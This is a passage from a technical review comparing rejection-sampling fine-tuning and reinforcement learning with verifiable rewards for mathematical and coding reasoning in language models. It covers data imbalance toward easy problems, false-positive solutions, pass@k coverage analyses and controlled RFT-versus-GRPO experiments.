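Singh and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds are worthwhile by running a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. It reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. This favors repeated rounds, but a difference of 1.6 points is weak evidence. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training problems rose from 2,000 to 4,000. Singh and colleagues said this might be due to variation between training runs, which they lacked the resources to repeat.

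For programming, the training set was 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second lowered accuracy on both the APPS test problems and HumanEval, a separate coding test. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which is the usual sign of overfitting. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, and Singh and colleagues suspect that this made overfitting more likely.

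The gains also depended on difficulty. Singh and colleagues grouped the MATH problems by how often the base model solved them. Every group improved, but the largest gains came on problems it had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The group below 25% mixes problems the model solved once in five attempts with problems it may never have solved. Pass@k, which they also measured, gives more direct evidence about the second kind.

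In majority voting, a developer samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer, with no answer key. With 64 samples per problem, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 44.02% on MATH before training, which is higher than its single-attempt score after three rounds. Similarly, LLaMA-7B trained only on human solutions scored 48.7% on GSM8K by voting over 100 samples, compared with 41.7% in a single attempt after RFT. The earlier models could therefore already achieve much of the method's single-attempt accuracy with more attempts, as sharpening would predict. Voting scores also rose after training, to 48.82% for PaLM 2 and 52.7% for LLaMA-7B.

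### Easy problems supply most of the data

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem favors the easy ones, as the arithmetic above showed. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned for mathematics, solved about 40% of the problems in the DeepMath problem set on nearly every attempt and failed about 18% on nearly every attempt.

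In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular training set that includes rejection-sampled solutions to MATH problems. Level 5 is the hardest level in MATH and has the most problems, but it accounted for only 10.5% of the sampled solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no sampled solution.

Repeating the procedure can leave even fewer solutions to difficult problems in the training data. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that these solutions almost disappeared over successive rounds. *AdaSTaR* (2025) likewise shows that problems a model trains on too little in early rounds tend to remain undertrained later.

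Tong and colleagues' remedy is to keep sampling hard problems for longer. They built one training set by sampling each problem until it had 40 correct solutions, and another by raising that target with the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. They trained four models on each of these sets and on an ordinary set of the same size, about 590,000 examples. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

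| Model trained | Same number of samples per problem | Same number of correct solutions | More correct solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% |

Favoring hard problems raised the accuracy of the two smaller general-purpose models by almost seven points. It slightly lowered the accuracy of all four models on GSM8K, where few problems are hard enough to drop out of the training data.

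However, this is mostly evidence about distillation, because all the solutions came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The closest case to self-generated RFT in the table is DeepSeekMath-7B, the pretrained relative of that model, which gained only 0.6 points. Tong and colleagues think its extensive mathematical pretraining had already covered most of what it could learn from these problems, so new problems would help it more than new solutions.

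Evidence suggests that self-generated RFT has a modest benefit. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found that iterated RFT worked better when hard problems were given more weight than when all problems were weighted equally. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) makes a model's attempts more varied by adding random embeddings, the vectors a model receives as input. On hard problems, this raised the share of correct attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 5.54% to 17.45%. Training the model on the resulting solutions, which also covered more of the problems, gave a score 1.66 points higher than training it on solutions from ordinary sampling.

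Extra sampling takes a lot of compute because the last few problems need most of the attempts. Tong and colleagues estimate that about five million samples would give 90% of problems their 40 correct solutions. They went beyond 95% in their own experiments, which took about 150 million samples and 160 GPU-days. They also tried a method that needs less sampling, ensuring only that every hard problem had at least one correct solution, but it hardly helped on MATH. Training on a single correct solution to a hard problem may therefore teach a model very little.

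### Right answers with faulty reasoning

False positives make up a larger share of the kept solutions for hard problems than for easy ones. Suppose 1% of attempts at any problem reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the model also solves a problem properly in 49% of attempts, one in 50 kept solutions is faulty. If it does so in only 1% of attempts, half are faulty.

Correcting the imbalance between easy and hard problems can therefore lower the quality of the data. *AdaSTaR* found that when harder problems were sampled more often, the model's reasoning got worse and false positives increased, so it includes more easy problems while the model is still weak. Tong and colleagues kept every solution with a right answer, including those found only after a very large number of failed attempts.

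*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds false positives, solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, across different models and benchmarks. Drawing more samples does not make them much rarer. A model trained on them may seem to learn correct reasoning when it is only learning to reach correct answers. For example, in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025), after fine-tuning that rewarded only correct answers, a model's reasoning was right much less often than its answers, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. On multiple-choice questions, the model often misjudged some of the options and still picked the right one.

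Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter. It keeps a solution only if the final answer is right and three further checks succeed:

- At least 80% of the calculations that a program can find in the text are correct.
- No quantity changes sharply and without explanation between distant steps.
- The numbers make sense for the problem, so that a count of people, for example, is a non-negative whole number.

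Zhang applied this filter to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of the model that reasons at length before it answers. In the first round, the model wrote about 60,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems, and 46,836 of them had the right answer. The stricter filter rejected about a third of these. Zhang then ran five rounds with each filter and, for comparison, five rounds on one random solution per problem, right or wrong.

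| GSM8K accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Right answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and reasoning checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The two filters performed about equally well in the first round, so the advantage of the stricter one developed in later rounds. The advantage also held on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems not used in training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the reasoning checks and to 46.2% with the answer check alone.

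The comparison between the two filters is better evidence that choosing correct solutions helps than the total gain of 10.5 points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points in the first round even with no filter, so some of the improvement did not come from choosing correct solutions. The tests cut the model off after 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model of this kind. Training may partly have taught it to finish within that limit, which would raise accuracy under either filter.

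It is also unclear how many of the rejected solutions were unsound. Zhang inspected 100 of them by hand and estimated that the filter had wrongly rejected between about 2% and 4%. The filter also accepts some faulty solutions. A solution passes the arithmetic check automatically if it has no calculations that the program can recognize. The check would also miss the mistake in the German class problem, where the model took a fourth of the whole class instead of a fourth of the newcomers. These checks suit grade-school arithmetic, but competition mathematics would need stronger ones.

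### Gains on current open models

The largest recent gains come from models that had only been pretrained. Chen and colleagues ran iterated RFT on 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.6% to 48.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 29.6% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 29.9%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

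A single round can also have a large effect. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew eight samples for each of 3,000 MATH problems and compared training on the correct ones with training on human solutions to the same problems. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After training on human solutions | After training on its own correct solutions |
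|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 33.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.0% | 21.3% | 37.9% |

The models' own solutions were the better training data in every row, as they were for PaLM 2. But the size of the gains is less certain. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.3% on MATH before training, whereas Chen and colleagues measured it at 69.0% on a 500-problem sample of the same benchmark. This gap suggests that a model's score before training depends heavily on prompts and scoring, and some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

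In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of problems seems to have mattered more than the supply of correct solutions. When they took 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a larger and more varied collection than MATH, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model produced fewer correct solutions, but its average rose to 35.9%. This casts doubt on their conclusion, based on the small gain in the top row, that RFT needs a capable model that can supply enough good solutions.

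The model in the bottom row had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and training on its own correct solutions made it worse. Its accuracy fell most on easy problems, dropping from 80.5% to 63.6% on GSM8K, while its AIME score barely changed.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, also found little gain for a model that had already been extensively tuned. They used a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sample solutions to 5,000 problems, with up to 100 more samples for each problem that remained unsolved after a few attempts. They then trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct solutions. Its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.6% on GSM8K and rose from 74.2% to 74.4% on MATH-500, a gain of one problem out of 500.

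## Solvable problems before and after training, counted by repeated sampling

A pass@k curve plots pass@k against k, the number of attempts. If training only sharpens a model, the trained model scores higher at one attempt and the base model catches up as k grows. If training makes new problems solvable, the trained model still scores higher however large k gets. If training makes old problems unsolvable, the base model can overtake it. Researchers have often drawn these curves for RLVR but rarely for RFT.

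### Direct measurements of RFT

Singh and colleagues compared the larger pretrained PaLM 2 model before and after ReST-EM. The trained model had the higher pass@k at every k they plotted, so there was no sign that training had reduced coverage. Its lead was usually largest at a single attempt, which is consistent with sharpening. The curves are averages, though, so they don't show whether the two models solved the same problems.

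Temperature may explain part of the lead. Singh and colleagues sampled the training solutions at a temperature of 0.7 but used 1.0 when sampling for the curves. A model trained on the less random samples will produce less random output at 1.0 than the base model does, so the higher temperature may hurt the base model more.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked at individual problems. They first fine-tuned three open models on the solutions supplied with each dataset. In each later round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem from the latest model and trained it further on the correct ones. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.9% for Llama 2 7B, from 61.8% to 68.9% for Mistral 7B and from 66.4% to 69.1% for Llama 3 8B. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever round did best on the test. Accuracy generally stopped improving or fell after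 four or five rounds.

To find out what the extra accuracy consisted of, Wu, Li and Liu collected the test problems that a later Mistral model solved with greedy decoding and the first fine-tuned model did not. They gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved nearly all of them at least once. They concluded that the later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce.

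This is the most direct evidence that RFT sharpens existing ability, but the test would miss some kinds of new ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 20, greedy decoding will probably still fail, so the test leaves that problem out. The test also compares the problems the model can solve after RFT with those solvable by a model that had already learned from the supplied solutions. One of the four datasets, CommonsenseQA, offers five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

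The solutions also became less varied. Wu, Li and Liu drew 50 solutions per problem after each round and measured the variety of their wording, their meaning and, in mathematics, their equations. All three measures fell over the rounds, for both correct and incorrect solutions. A model can lose variety and still solve the same problems, since each problem needs only one working method. But the models trained on GSM8K got worse at the algebra problems in MATH, which suggests that the loss of variety did some harm outside the training set.

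ReST-EM restarts from the pretrained model in every round, whereas Wu, Li and Liu kept training the latest model, which could let any narrowing build up over rounds. This difference might affect coverage, but neither group compared the two approaches on it.

Coverage can also fall within a single training run. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@1 rose reliably during supervised fine-tuning of reasoning models, while pass@k fell quickly. Their evidence is about supervised fine-tuning in general, not self-generated RFT in particular. Averaging the parameters of the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with those of an early one recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1.

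Dang and colleagues explain pass@k using the average and spread of single-attempt success rates across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts the first reaches 99.6%, while the second stays at 50% however many it gets. Raising the temperature makes success rates more even but lowers their average, whereas averaging the parameters can improve both. Since such a simple step recovers the lost problems, training seems to have made their solutions rare without erasing what the model needed to produce them.

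### Pass@k curves under reinforcement learning

The best-known curves come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and concern RLVR. Most of the mathematics comparisons start from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. Other developers had trained these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues sampled each model up to 1,024 times per problem, both before and after training, with the same prompts and settings.

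The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than the trained model at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming problems and in mathematics problems with images.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table shows how both measures changed during GRPO training.

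| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on test problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. How much RLVR reduces coverage therefore depends a good deal on when the developer stops training. Five other RLVR algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems, close to the base model's 69.1%, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

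Lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems before RLVR and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23. On a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, a different model solved 23 before training and 20 afterward, losing four problems and gaining one.

Coverage may fall because trained models are less random, so extra attempts mostly repeat earlier ones. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained models' temperature until their outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base models'. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base models', so lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of eight also raised coverage a little.

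These losses may be smaller with RFT, because RLVR also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which RFT does not do directly. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised the whole pass@k curve, so training on correct solutions need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve when a stronger model writes those solutions.

### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide a swap. If training adds ten solvable problems and removes ten others, pass@k stays the same. Wu and colleagues, who defined accessible problems in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore sampled both models equally often on every problem and sorted the problems into four groups:

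- **Preserved:** both models solve the problem at least once.
- **Gained:** only the trained model solves it.
- **Lost:** only the base model solves it.
- **Never solved:** neither model solves it.

The main subject was ProRL, a family of Nvidia models trained from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with an unusually long run of GRPO. To keep the model exploring, the developers penalized drift from a reference model and periodically reset that reference, among other measures.

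In 2025, the ProRL developers argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. As Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarize the case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the developers reported new reasoning patterns after training and suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. They also acknowledged that pass@k had fallen in some cases. Four of ProRL's eight authors later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which is much less optimistic.

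The table gives the counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2 and five other models trained with RLVR. Wu and colleagues drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects, except for OLMo-2, where they drew 256.

| Model after RLVR | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
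| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance, because even an unchanged model will solve a very hard problem in one batch of samples and miss it in the next. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had 223 changes, so chance alone would give about 112 of each, give or take 15. It gained 48 problems and lost 175, which is far outside that range. The splits for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2 are within the range expected from chance, so those two models may have lost nothing overall.

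The raw counts also make losses look more common relative to gains than they are, because the base model solved far more problems than it failed. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the problems that its base model had failed, and it failed 6.8% of those that its base model had solved. Mathematics accounted for only nine of the 48 gains but 62 of the 175 losses.

Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on which ProRL's developers had reported large improvements. The base model often wrote its answers in a form that the verifier rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the verifier accept more notations, so that a model would not score higher just for formatting its answers correctly.

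ProRL did better than the base model on several puzzles at every sample size tested. In Boxnet, a planning task, it solved 49.2% of problems within 16,384 attempts, against 34.5% for the base model. The gap had hardly changed since 4,096 attempts, so a few more samples would not have closed it. This is the strongest evidence in the data that training made new problems solvable. But on a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led the base model by 28% to 4% with one attempt and trailed it by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

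Longer training did not help in the one run that Wu and colleagues followed from start to finish. They applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to ProRL's starting model and drew 256 samples per problem at regular intervals. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained five and lost 61. The run lacked some of ProRL's measures for sustaining exploration, so it doesn't rule out that a carefully managed long run can do better.

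### Gains from a curriculum with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They start from a weakness that GRPO shares with RFT, which is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every sample fails. In GRPO, this happens because the samples' relative scores are all zero.

Their method runs for three rounds, each with three steps:

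1. They sample the current model 256 times per problem to find out which problems it solves easily, rarely or not at all.
2. They choose 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to them.
3. They apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point on average, but the effect varied widely. On the 2025 AIME, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 20% to 10%.

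Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that each model failed in all 256 attempts. Summed over the five models, this count fell from 538 before training to 350 after. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, which implies that they failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

Teacher solutions are a tiny part of the training data, at 60 examples per model, but they cover exactly the problems on which RLVR and RFT get stuck. The main experiments compare the full method with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so they don't separate the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's. The result is therefore evidence about RLVR combined with a little distillation, and it can't show that a model learns to solve new problems from its own samples alone.

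The counts of unsolved problems don't match the pass@256 scores for several models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B at 15.2% on MATH-500 with a single attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an older and smaller model of the same kind, at 94%. This gap suggests that the tests cut off the newer model's long solutions or failed to recognize its answers. If so, the base model may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems, but its solutions were unfinished or incorrectly formatted.

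### What a given number of samples can show

A run of failures limits a model's success rate on a problem but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The highest rate that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The success rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures, or 0.3% after 1,024. The "unsolved" problems in Cai and colleagues' experiment may therefore include some that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts. An RFT developer who drew a few hundred samples per problem would often find correct solutions to these.

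On the dice puzzles in Reasoning Gym, the measured gain from training depends on the number of samples. With 64 attempts per puzzle, ProRL solved all of them and its base model solved 20%, but with 8,192 attempts, both models solved all of them.

The opposite difficulty arises when the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME within 8,192 attempts, all 40 from a 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set, and 499 of the 500 in MATH-500. Training could add at most one solvable problem across these three tests, so finding no gains on them is almost no evidence about whether training can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

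Guessing further weakens the evidence from mathematics. A program that picks an AIME answer at random is right once in a thousand tries. Its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries is

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

Uniform random guessing has a more than 99.9% chance of hitting the correct answer to an AIME problem at least once in 8,192 tries. With that many attempts, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME and an early version of ProRL solved 83.3%, both worse than random guessing would do. Language models clearly don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 8,192 attempts is very weak evidence that a model can solve an AIME problem.

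Guessing also favors the model with more varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much more concentrated than its base model's, while its accuracy over 32 attempts rose from 54.5% to 65.4% on average. A model that repeats the same wrong answer makes fewer distinct guesses, so its pass@k can fall even if it reasons as well as before. The base model may therefore have solved some of the "lost" AIME problems only by guessing.

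### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, a measure that excludes lucky guesses by counting a solution only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. It uses the standard pass@k estimator, with c now the number of solutions that meet both conditions. Because there are too many solutions to check by hand, they use a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each one several times.

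They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 contest, whose solutions the base model could not have memorized because the contest took place after its training data ended. The two models differed little on the easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

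Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The base model's successes were therefore not all luck. But six problems are too few to settle which model can solve more, and these were 7-billion-parameter models, much smaller than those Wen and colleagues tested.

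The automatic judge can also make errors. Wen and colleagues inspected problems where the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every correct answer, and they agreed with the rejections. That check can catch solutions that were wrongly rejected, but not ones that were wrongly accepted. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 1% of attempts, and the judge misses the fault 5% of the time. After 1,024 attempts, the chance that at least one faulty solution has passed is 40%. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

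Wu and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They list answer-only checking as a limitation of their study and note that even rare false positives can change the results when there are many samples, but they still classify problems with the benchmarks' own verifiers.

Programming problems give clearer evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained with RLVR, had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference. On one version, the base model scored 62.8% and the trained model 62.5%. On another, they scored 64.1% and 63.4%. Guessing can't explain the disagreement, but the base model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or a difference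 in the two groups' settings may have affected the results.

Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, GRPO on average makes sound reasoning more likely. The same logic applies to RFT. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning does so 2% of the time, then 83% of the solutions that pass an answer check are sound, and training on them moves the model toward sound reasoning. The assumption fails on problems where a model's misconception produces the right answer. After 400 steps of DAPO, roughly 30% of the correct answers to a typical training problem that the model had fully learned still contained faulty reasoning.

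Wen and colleagues tested one round of RFT by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on its own correct-answer solutions to the DAPO training problems. On the AIME, the resulting model began to rely less on guessing than the base model. When they instead distilled DAPO-Qwen-32B by training the base model on its solutions, the result nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on both measures. They conclude that the base model could not have produced such solutions by direct sampling. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the RLVR model's solutions are much better training data on average. The base model's own samples could include a few equally good solutions that an answer check would not distinguish from the rest.

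## Controlled comparisons with reinforcement learning

Direct comparisons of RFT and RLVR help show how far evidence about one applies to the other. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained one model with both methods, using the same problems and verifier. GRPO raised greedy accuracy by 7 to 12 points, while a single round of RFT barely changed it. Other researchers have found much smaller differences.

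### RFT and GRPO on the same problems

Chaudhry added a small set of parameters to Qwen3-4B-Base, which is only pretrained, and trained those while leaving the original ones fixed. The task was a number puzzle that a program can generate and solve. For example, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of eight, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

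There were three sets of training problems:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
- **Mixed:** 33 easy problems, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 hard ones, which the base model solved at most once in eight attempts.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved at least once and failed at least once.

Chaudhry ran each method on each set three times with different random seeds. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model, removed wrong answers and exact duplicates, and trained on the rest for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with 64 solutions sampled from the current model at each step. This came to 19,200 samples for each method on the easy and mixed sets, but only 14,016 for RFT on the curated set.

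Before training, Chaudhry registered predictions and a rule that a difference would count as real only if it exceeded twice the variation between seeds and went in the same direction on a separate set of harder puzzles. The tuning favored RFT, which used the best of nine settings for each problem set, while GRPO used a single recipe based on earlier work.

The table gives greedy accuracy and average accuracy over eight random samples on 300 test puzzles, and pass@64 on 100 of them.

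| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of RFT, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
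| GRPO, rewarding format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random rewards | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

In the registered comparison, on the curated set, GRPO's greedy accuracy was 10.9 points higher than RFT's, but GRPO also used more samples. Chaudhry added comparisons on the easy and mixed sets after seeing the test results. In these, both methods used the same number of samples, and GRPO still led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, so the extra samples probably don't explain its lead on the curated set.

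GRPO's solutions were longer and hit the token limit more often, and any solution cut off by the limit counted as a failure. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off RFT solution were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO solution as wrong. On the harder puzzles, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's solutions, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these results.

GRPO gained most on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test puzzles, the RFT models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. RFT may have done worse because it had few correct solutions to hard problems to train on. These problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct solutions, because Chaudhry did not cap the number kept per problem.

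A cap might have narrowed the gap, but the imbalance can't fully explain it. GRPO also did better on the easy set, where every problem had plenty of correct solutions, and training with GRPO on easy problems alone raised accuracy on hard ones to 40.7%. About 72% of the base model's samples on the easy set were already correct, so filtering them changed little.

Chaudhry predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained only on problems the base model sometimes solves. GRPO in effect trains only on such problems, since it learns nothing from a problem when all eight samples get the same score. The prediction failed, as RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated set than on the mixed one. That difference may be noise, because testing the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

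GRPO's selection of problems also changes as the model improves, unlike a list fixed before training. On the mixed set, the share of problems whose samples all got the same score rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end.

No form of training raised pass@64. This is consistent with sharpening, but the base model already solved 98 of the 100 problems, which left almost no room for improvement.

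### Learning to stop and state an answer

RFT raised sampled accuracy by about 9 to 12 points but hardly changed greedy accuracy. The base model's most probable solution was correct much more often than a random sample, and RFT mainly improved the random samples.

Part of that gain may not come from better puzzle solving. In one control experiment, Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for finishing within the token limit and stating a final answer, whether right or wrong. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%, higher than after any of the RFT runs. The base model stated its answer explicitly in 77% of samples, the single-round RFT models in 82% to 85%, and the model rewarded for format in 99%.

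Greedy accuracy fell to 63.7% with the format reward, and random rewards lowered both measures. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy therefore seems to depend on rewarding correct answers. Chaudhry ran each control only once.

Rewarding format worked as well as rewarding correctness on 500 GSM8K problems not used for training in this experiment. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.2% with the format reward, to 92.7–93.3% with the correctness reward (ordinary GRPO), and to 90.9–91.9% with single-round RFT. When a model already does well on GSM8K, a gain of a few points may come entirely from clearer answers.

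### Fresh samples

To test how much GRPO gains from sampling the current model at every step, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated set, sampling from the latest model each time. Greedy accuracy was 3.2 points higher than after one round, which closes about 30% of the gap with GRPO. This estimate is rough because the three-round version also trained for more steps and on more solutions, and the gain is only slightly larger than the variation between machines.

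Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, refreshed the samples far more often and found almost no gap. In each iteration, they took 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampled four solutions to each from the current model and trained it on the correct ones. This amounts to iterated RFT with many short rounds, which they call RAFT after the earlier method for learning from human preferences.

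A second version, RAFT++, adds two corrections from reinforcement learning. It adjusts for how much the model has changed since generating a solution, and it stops raising a token's probability once the increase passes a set limit. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
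| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

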